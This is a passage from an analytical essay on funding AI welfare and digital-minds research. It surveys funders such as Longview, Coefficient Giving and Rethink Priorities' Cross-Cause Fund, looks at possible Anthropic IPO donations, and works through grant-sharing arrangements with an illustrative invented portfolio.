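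The consortium has already changed. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* notes that The Navigation Fund has transferred this work to the Astera Institute. Astera also plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on neuroscience, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience. That is about $60 million a year, many times Birnbaum's estimate for the whole digital minds field. But much of this research may never bear on AI, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as AI welfare funding.

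Companies pay for some of the work. Anthropic supported a 2024 report called *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and hired a researcher, Kyle Fish, to work on the subject. It also arranged an outside assessment of one of its models by Eleos and made internal commitments about keeping promises to models. According to Eleos, a working group on digital minds helped shape many early steps like these, so a little field-building may have had a large effect. Longview reports that Google DeepMind has also hired people to work on these questions. Neither company appears to have published what it spends.

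| Funder | What it supports | Published sums |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Grants and fellowships on digital minds | Typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million, but no total |
| Macroscopic Ventures | The 2025 consortium | No separate figure |
| Astera Institute | Work taken over from The Navigation Fund, and neuroscience | Over $600 million in ten years, for neuroscience |
| Anthropic | Staff, tests and protections for its own models | None |
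| Coefficient Giving | Two earlier grants in Montreal | $448,483 |

Coefficient Giving has apparently announced no grant for digital minds since Good Ventures reopened to the subject in October 2025. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on AI alignment, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported. If the digital minds field spends $5 million a year, that amount would fund the whole field for 32 years.

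A shortage of people may limit AI welfare more than a shortage of money. If AI welfare has 40 full-time workers and $4 million, and AI safety has 3,000 and $300 million, both fields have $100,000 per worker. These figures fall within Birnbaum's ranges. Longview also calls the small number of people the main bottleneck. But few people will train for a field with hardly any jobs, so years without money can cause a shortage of people.

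The estimate of low millions may also be becoming outdated. Eleos' 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, lists a salary of about $202,000 to $429,000, so one senior hire could cost more than the group's whole budget two years earlier. Other organisations want to expand into the area. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*, for example, sought $3.9 million, partly to investigate new areas such as digital rights.

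### Has Anthropic's new wealth reached the field?

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could greatly change these sums. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at about $144 billion, based on the closing price on 23 November. One ten-thousandth of that is $14.4 million, probably more than the digital minds field spends in a year.

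There is no public sign that any of it has reached AI welfare, and most of it cannot be distributed yet. About half of this value is in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares and has no timetable for paying out. The examples in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) are large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to specific populations, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI. The document does not mention AI welfare.

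Anthropic employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company adds one or three shares for each one pledged, depending on how long the employee has worked there. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders have promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic describes these promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money.

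Reporters mostly expect donations from Anthropic's founders and staff to go to causes other than AI welfare. *From Carnegie to Claude* (AFP, 2026) notes that many of them have close ties to effective altruism, which favours causes such as AI safety and global health. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities are hoping for gifts to causes from global health to animal welfare. The head of Wild Animal Initiative had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Anthropic's staff might take a special interest in AI welfare because they work with the models every day, but this is a guess.

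Large gifts could also compromise the independence of groups such as Eleos, which assess whether a company's products might be suffering. If such a group relied on gifts of Anthropic stock, its income would depend partly on the success of the products it was assessing. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to predict. Shareholders might prefer findings that the models are fine, since other findings could bring new costs and regulation. But a company can also benefit from appearing to care about its models, or from a public belief that they have rich inner lives.

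A gift's independence from Anthropic depends on its source. Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so a grant from it would be close to a payment from the company. An employee who gives personally may disagree with the company, though the value of the gift still depends on Anthropic's share price. Macroscopic Ventures and Dustin Moskovitz, who already fund the field, were also early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson has said that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

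### Does catastrophic risk act as a second bar?

For its 2026 applied grants, Longview Philanthropy describes ideal applicants as people who understand how digital minds issues interact with catastrophic risk from AI. Its 2025 wording was almost the same but referred to "existential risk", a term it kept for its fellowships. This criterion resembles a strictest-bar rule because it brings the concerns of one worldview into the funding of another.

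As written, however, Longview's criterion is much milder than a strictest-bar rule, which would require a welfare project to also score at least 1 for catastrophic risk. The criterion concerns what applicants know, and it describes only the ideal ones. The redesigned legal project above scores −0.1 for catastrophic risk, so it would fail a strictest-bar rule. It could do well under Longview's criterion, because its designers had noticed the safety problem and mostly solved it.

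This seems sensible, because some protections for AI could weaken control over it, and careless campaigning could provoke a backlash. An applicant can also learn the basics fairly quickly, but more reading wouldn't make a study of machine pleasure useful for defending against a rogue AI.

The criterion could still become a second bar in practice. Reviewers who spend most of their time on catastrophic risk may favour applicants who talk as they do. Longview also wants to attract religious scholars, neuroscientists and people from countries where few work on digital minds, and these applicants are the least likely to know the literature on AI risk. In 2025, the manager of its Digital Sentience Fund wrote of being most excited about work that looks good under a variety of worldviews. This preference slightly resembles the strictest-bar rule, because it can favour projects that nobody dislikes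 over a project that people with one worldview would love. Outsiders can't tell how much any of this matters without knowing which applications Longview rejected and why.

Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals required them to be relevant to catastrophic risk, but this requirement applied only to that programme's money. It did not stop another programme from funding AI welfare.

### The dispute over the Digital Sentience Fund

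One commenter on Longview's description of its funds endorsed its Frontier AI Fund, which supports AI safety, but declined to endorse its Digital Sentience Fund. They expected the Digital Sentience Fund to support miscellaneous research and unfocused field-building, which they felt "only barely positive" about. They wanted a funder to start from its final goals, such as preventing an AI takeover or making the long-term future go well if no takeover happens, and work backwards to what people should do now. They held this view weakly and had not looked into the fund closely.

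The fund's manager replied that the fund did aim to work back from a good long-term future, as long as the work related fairly directly to the wellbeing of AIs. Preventing a takeover also counted, but carried less weight. The manager disagreed with the commenter about how to get there, and thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways, because the projects the commenter liked would need engineers, lawyers and policy researchers, most of whom do not exist yet. A funder can choose to train lawyers rather than programmers and suggest topics to them, but cannot control much beyond that.

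The manager also gave a rough breakdown of recent spending. About 50% went to field-building, 40% to research, a little over 10% to work with AI companies and 10% to everything else. (The shares are approximate and add up to more than 100%.) Perhaps a tenth of the field-building and a quarter of the research concerned the role of AI minds in society, including trade with them, rather than understanding those minds. Leaving the smaller categories aside, that comes to

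0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 15%

of the total. The manager most wanted to expand this part and the work with companies.

The commenter was somewhat reassured but still thought the field-building had roughly no value. They feared that most recruits would ask whether today's AIs are conscious or how to improve their welfare in the short term. The commenter cared about what self-replicating spacecraft might fill the universe with, and doubted that the fund could steer people towards that question later. They also acknowledged that there might be no great grants of the kind they wanted.

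Someone else found the distinction odd. They argued that a political decision will probably determine which minds people create in large numbers, and that the best preparation may be a community that is known for good research and has good relations with the people who will decide. That community would have to study whether near-future AIs are conscious. The commenter replied that they were unsure what people should do now, but expected those who started with the distant future to make progress.

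The manager's argument is stronger on practical grounds because the commenter had no alternative list of projects. But the doubt about steering people is reasonable, and donors could check it in a few years by looking at what the fund's fellows work on. Birnbaum raises a related worry that we may learn little about the moral weight of later systems from research on early ones.

Both sides of the argument put the long-term future first, so neither gives priority to AI systems already in use, even in a discussion of a fund for digital minds. One argument for this order is that today's systems may have no welfare to protect. In a survey of experts that Birnbaum cites, the median estimate was a 50% chance that anyone will have created a digital mind by 2050. But if today's systems do have welfare, the long-term measure would count only the effect that helping them has on later systems.

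### Is AI welfare still an orphan cause?

AI welfare is no longer an orphan cause at Longview, which has a fund for it and a manager who looks for projects, and has held two rounds of public calls. Most orphan causes have less support than this.

AI welfare is apparently still an orphan cause at Coefficient Giving. None of the funds it has named is specifically for digital minds, and it lists no team for them within its catastrophic-risk division. A lack of money can't be the reason, because the division expects to make around $1 billion in grants in 2026 and says its biggest constraint is people.

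Limited staff time may explain more. The average grantmaker in that division is responsible for more than $10 million a year. A specialist in AI welfare would struggle to spend that much in a field whose total funding is in the low millions, so the division would have to devote a specialist's time, one of its scarcest resources, to an unusually small portfolio. It could decide against this without doubting that AI systems might matter. This reason will weaken if Longview's grants produce more organisations that can use funding. For now, the cause depends heavily on one small team at Longview and on donors whose names and contributions are mostly private.

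## Which ways of funding a straddling cause would suit AI welfare?

A large funder that wanted to join Longview in funding AI welfare would have to decide who judges the proposals and whose budget the money comes from. In an ordinary programme, one team judges the proposals and provides the money, but some arrangements separate these roles.

### Giving the cause to one budget

The quickest solution is to assign the cause to an existing team. Coefficient Giving did something like this in June 2026 for a subject between its health and AI programmes. Most of its work on health, science and growth did not focus on the possibility that AI would transform the world, according to its *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, while its AI programme dealt with catastrophes. Neither was clearly responsible for problems such as a country losing its call centres to AI, along with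 the taxes that pay for its clinics.

The health side took on the subject and expected to spend $10–30 million, although there was not yet much of a field. It offered less than $100,000 for exploratory work, up to $1 million for a new hire or a very small organisation, and up to $10 million for larger projects. Mousa also set the boundary with the neighbouring fund, which would keep any work mainly about extinction-level threats. The funder had no firm idea of what the strongest proposals would look like, and it was keen to seed new organisations.

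AI welfare would be harder to place, because the health team already counted everyone this call aims to help. Applicants must still say who benefits, by how much and at what cost, and the funder is very unlikely to support research without a clear path to impact. If the catastrophic-risk team took over AI welfare on similar terms, it might count only part of the cause's value. It might pay for tests of whether models describe themselves truthfully, but probably not for research on whether they can suffer.

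Coefficient Giving has since looked for other unclaimed problems. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to work on AI safety problems "that no one owns". Its *Request for Proposals: Launchpad Funds* seeks areas that "fall through the cracks of existing funder programs", such as air quality, which affects many diseases, whereas funders often specialise in one. AI welfare would be a poor fit for Launchpad because the money is only for global health and wellbeing and goes to funds that could eventually spend $100 million or more.

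The Launchpad call also mentions a "current 1,000x bar", half the 2,000x that Coefficient Giving states elsewhere. If the health bar has fallen that far, the health team could now fund some straddling projects alone.

### Pooling money from several donors

Several donors can also support a separate fund for a cause. Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund* cites an estimate that lead poisoning causes 1.5 million deaths a year. Until recently, philanthropists had spent only about $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for diseases such as malaria. Good Ventures gave the new fund $20 million over four years, and Open Philanthropy reported that other partners had given over $80 million, more than four times as much. Some of those partners might have funded work on lead anyway.

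Open Philanthropy's *LEAF — Lead Exposure Reduction* dates the grant to September 2024, three months after Good Ventures said it would not, by default, enter new causes. Lead was presumably not a new cause, since the grant came under public health policy, but a pooled fund let the work grow while the main donor was trying to simplify its giving. Open Philanthropy managed the fund but thought of it as a grantee, and the fund listed its grants on its own website.

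In June 2026, the Center for Global Development's *Round 2* (2026) announced up to $5 million for research on lead, in a joint call with Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2026) has also launched a $165 million pooled fund to help poorer countries adjust to cuts in health aid. Outside effective altruism, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Climate and Health Funders Coalition Awards $225 Million in First Year* (2026) describes a group of funders that jointly support work that straddles climate and health.

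A pooled fund can help a field survive the loss of a donor. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) makes this argument for health, and after 2024 it applies at least as well to animals and AI. AI welfare already has a pool in Longview's Digital Sentience Fund, so a large funder could contribute to that one. But donors to the lead-exposure fund all want to reduce lead exposure, whereas one donor to an AI welfare pool may want better theories of consciousness and another may want protections for models already in use, so the pool's manager still has to choose between them.

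A manager paid $300,000 a year would cost $1.2 million over four years, which is 24% of a $5 million pool but just over 1% of a $104 million pool.

### Splitting the bill for each grant

In a shared grant, each bucket pays in proportion to its own benefit, which leaves no bucket worse off as long as the relative scores add up to at least 1. No large funder appears to do exactly this, but Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform run by Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure, comes fairly close. It shows funders the applications and almost all of the evaluations before they commit any money. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, if two funders giving $9 million and $1 million both want a $500,000 project, they pay $450,000 and $50,000 respectively.

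The platform charges 5% of each grant, with 3% going to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators. It is meant to stop funders waiting for one another to pay, and its rule is easy to apply because nobody has to measure benefits. But the process starts from what each funder values most, so it may do little for a project that every funder ranks fifth.

Within a single foundation, teams still have a reason to understate their interest, and those without a numerical bar can't score a proposal relative to one. Usually nobody is responsible for asking three teams about the same proposal, either.

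Having several teams score each proposal also takes staff time. Suppose three teams each spend $10,000 of it on a proposal whose scores add up to 1.2. The gain is 20% of the grant, so the grant has to be at least $150,000 to cover the $30,000 spent on review. Many AI welfare grants are smaller than that. It would be cheaper for the teams to agree once a year on what each will contribute to the whole field, and then let one specialist choose the grants.

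### Keeping a reserve for causes without a home

A funder could instead set aside money for causes that no bucket funds, as UKRI did for research that crossed its councils' boundaries. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to do something similar by topping up its budget for straightforward charity if its other choices left that budget too small.

The best argument for a reserve is the "outlier opportunities" principle from the 2018 post. Under this principle, a funder deeply unsure between two worldviews it finds plausible should give up a modest amount of good by one worldview's standard to do an extraordinary amount by the other's. The first money spent in a new area might be such an opportunity.

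That argument justifies only the first money spent in a field. Suppose the first $1 million has a relative score of 3, the second 1.5 and the third 0.8. The reserve should stop after $2 million, because the third million scores below 1. A manager who relied on the average of all three, almost 1.8, would wrongly fund the third as well. In AI welfare, Longview and its partners have already spent the first few million, so a new funder's money would probably be more like the second or third million in this example, though the funder might still find opportunities they had missed.

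Two further ideas in the post would help AI welfare. One is that if two worldviews seem equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy follows one of them, fairness may be a reason to give more to the other. The second is to pay for research that helps the funder decide how to divide its money, though Open Philanthropy expected to find few such opportunities. Research on AI consciousness would be a natural candidate, because a funder could use the answer to decide whether it needs to count AI systems at all.

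A reserve has no worldview behind it and so no obvious measure of success. Its manager could defend almost any grant as unusual. It would help to set a time limit, perhaps three years, after which a cause would have to move into one of the buckets or lose the reserve's funding.

### Redrawing the worldviews

Chappell would divide the buckets differently. The usual ones depend on whether animals count and whether future people count, and Chappell doesn't find either question especially uncertain. The harder questions are how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value, and how the full value of improving human lives compares with that of reducing suffering. People who trust the estimates will favour long shots. More sceptical people may prefer reliable ways of building up what humanity can do, such as improving health. Only people who doubt both the estimates and the case for building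 human capacity will put suffering first, and they have no reason to care which species is suffering.

This would help AI welfare in one way, because advocates would not have to persuade an animal programme that an AI is close enough to an animal. But the field would still straddle buckets. Relieving distress in today's models would compete for money with campaigns for hens, while preparing laws for far more numerous future systems would compete with AI safety. It is also unclear which bucket a happy AI life would count in.

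One commenter made the related objection that saving a person's life has value beyond the suffering it prevents or the work the person goes on to do, and so deserves its own bucket. Chappell replied that there is no sensible way to value saving a life over and above the benefit to the person saved. Shah worried that a bucket for human capacity would abandon the poorest. Chappell answered that the cost of saving a life probably varies more between countries than people's likely contributions do, so money from that bucket could still go to poor countries.

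Even if Chappell is right, a funder would have to re-sort programmes worth hundreds of millions of dollars to adopt his scheme, and AI welfare is far too small to justify that. Coefficient Giving's current list of worldviews does not follow the scheme.

### Comparing every fund in one model

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund has no fixed split between causes. It launched in May 2026 for donors who want their money to go wherever another dollar does the most good. By Rethink Priorities' count, only 2% of effective altruism's research on priorities in 2025 compared opportunities across causes.

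The model starts with what each recipient fund achieves, in the fund's own units. It credits health funds with years of life saved, years of illness averted and increases in income; animal funds with years of suffering averted in each kind of animal; and catastrophic-risk funds with the years of life they are expected to save. At launch, the model divided these effects into six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and calculated them under eight attitudes to risk.

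The researchers then score each fund under several worldviews, which differ on how much weight people and animals get, how much the far future matters and how to treat risk. Under a worldview that includes a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe soon, for instance, every fund that does not work on AI risk loses 10% of its score. The researchers give each worldview a credence, the share of their confidence that it deserves, and the credences add up to 1. Rethink Priorities said 14 worldviews influenced its recommended split.

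The model's next step is to combine these disagreements into one budget, and the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose that under a worldview with 80% credence, only a health fund has value, at 1 point per dollar, while under a worldview with 20% credence, only an AI welfare fund has value, at 20 points per dollar. Averaging gives the health fund 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the AI welfare fund 0.2 × 20 = 4, so AI welfare gets all the money until its best opportunities run out. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of the two worldviews' gains, weighted by credence, and would give AI welfare 20% of the budget. A researcher equally confident in both methods would average the two results and give it 60%.

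Rethink Priorities used nine such methods at launch, each with its own credence, and took a weighted average of their results. It has since revised the model and now describes six methods. Each method allocates an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, the model lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because they have already paid for some of their best projects.

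In its first round, Rethink Priorities distributed more than $700,000. It divided the money in the proportions calculated for $200 million, although the total was less than a single step in that calculation. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* justifies this by treating donors as one "megadonor" whose combined giving would exhaust the best opportunities. That assumption may suit large fields, but it makes the result depend on money the fund has not raised.

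### Does the data requirement recreate the gap?

The Cross-Cause Fund began with eight recipient funds. These included Longview's funds for nuclear weapons policy and AI safety, but not its Digital Sentience Fund. The launch post mentioned digital minds and wild animal welfare only as possible longer-term additions, and in late 2026 Rethink Priorities still described them as such, with democracy and climate change ahead of them. Some money may reach wild animals through EA Funds, whose animal fund is a recipient. Rethink Priorities also hopes to vet Macroscopic Ventures, so AI welfare might one day receive money through it.

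Rethink Priorities includes a fund in the model only if it can obtain or model data on the fund's cost-effectiveness and has the experience to judge its quality. Both conditions are reasonable, but they could recreate the gap that the model aims to close. A cause with no budget has few specialists, so few people estimate its cost-effectiveness, and without those estimates the model can't recommend a budget for it. Rethink Priorities does say that leaving a fund out is not a judgement on its value.

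The estimates can be rough. To estimate how many hens another dollar would help at The Humane League, an animal charity, Rethink Priorities combined an outside estimate with the charity's own figure. It multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15, because campaigns make reforms happen sooner, and then cut it by 70% to allow for the best opportunities already having been taken, a cut the author called "a rough guess". The result was about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

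Someone could make equally rough guesses about AI welfare, but would need to make more of them. The model has entries for chickens, fish, shrimps and other invertebrates, but none for AI systems. Adding AI systems would require a probability that they matter morally, a weight for their experiences if they do, and a way of counting them. Small changes in the weights for invertebrates already change where a lot of money goes because there are so many invertebrates, and future AI systems could outnumber them.

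A commenter, Nick Laing, also worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and asked critics to point to specific choices they thought were wrong. Critics can do this more easily with a published model than with a grantmaker's instincts. But including AI systems in the model would add many more choices to dispute, so Rethink Priorities has good reason to take its time including them.

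### The case against special treatment

All of these arrangements except a change in the worldviews could move money from good causes to worse ones. At 10 hens per dollar, a $5 million reserve for AI welfare could instead help about 50 million hens. Advocates for AI welfare need to explain why their cause should get the money when hen campaigns have already met a standard for funding.

The "orphan" label can also disguise weak proposals. If health, animal and AI staff all reject a proposal, its author can say that it falls between their budgets, when all three may have thought it was weak. A reserve for such proposals would attract more of them, and applicants would add a paragraph about pandemics or animals to qualify. The reserve's manager would also have a career interest in finding more proposals to fund.

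These objections are strong enough that the burden of proof should fall on the cause's advocates. A funder could test the claim by asking each team separately for the most it would pay towards a specific project if others covered the rest. The answers should come from the people who hold the budgets, because advocates will overestimate. The teams should also agree beforehand which of them counts each benefit, to avoid double counting.

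| What the teams' answers show | Likely problem | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| One team would pay the full cost | The proposal went to the wrong team | Give it to that team |
| No team would pay it all, but together they would | The value is split | Share the grant or pool the money |
| The offers fall short, though the teams count everyone who benefits | The project is weak | Decline |
| The offers fall short because no team counts the beneficiaries | The funder has not backed that worldview | Ask the donors whether it should |
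| The teams cannot give even a rough figure | Nobody knows the field | Pay for a short investigation |

The first two rows describe misfiled causes, and the third describes a weak one. An advocate for a weak cause would have trouble cheating this test, because teams that make offers are promising to spend their own money. A good cause could still fail if the teams bid low, or if the worldview that values it has no bucket. In the latter case, the donors face a moral question that dividing the bill can't settle.

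### A $5 million portfolio

The following portfolio is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. It contains the redesigned legal project from the previous section, which allows emergency shutdowns, and three other kinds of AI welfare work. The scores are relative, and the animal team's scores assume that it counts AI systems.

| Project | Cost | Catastrophic risk | Science | Animals and AI systems | Sum |
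|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI models | $1.5 million | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Consciousness research | $1.5 million | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Legal work | $1 million | −0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Training newcomers | $1 million | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If a single team funds the cause from its budget, what gets funded depends on which team it is. The catastrophic-risk team would fund only the tests, the animal team would fund only the legal work, and the science team would fund nothing. Even the catastrophic-risk team might not bother, because spending $1.5 million at a score of 1.1 gains it the equivalent of $150,000, which is half of a specialist's $300,000 salary.

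With shared grants, the first three projects go ahead and cost $4 million in total. The payments below include $100,000 from the animal team to the catastrophic-risk team as compensation for the legal work.

| Team | Pays | Gets the equivalent of |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | $1.06 million | $1.70 million |
| Science | $1.06 million | $1.35 million |
| Animals and AI systems | $1.88 million | $2.25 million |

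Together the teams gain the equivalent of $1.3 million, which easily covers one shared specialist. Sharing a specialist is probably the best arrangement for a funder with several buckets. One person judges all the proposals, the teams agree on their contributions once a year, and each project's total value has to justify its cost. Training newcomers isn't worth funding on these figures, although anyone who thinks a shortage of people is the field's main problem would rate it higher.

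The result depends heavily on whether the animal team gives AI systems any weight. If it gives them none, its whole column falls to zero and the sums become 1.3, 0.8, −0.1 and 0.5. Only the tests would still be funded, and the catastrophic-risk team would have paid for those anyway. Sharing costs therefore helps AI welfare only after a funder has decided that AI systems might matter morally.

The Cross-Cause Fund would currently give the portfolio nothing, because its model has no fund for AI welfare. If Rethink Priorities added one, the model would score that fund as a whole. The portfolio's average score is 1.22, so the training would get money along with the stronger projects. If the model then allocated $5 million of its imaginary $200 million to AI welfare, the same 2.5% share of a round the size of the first would be about $17,500, roughly a third of the smallest grant Longview typically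 makes.
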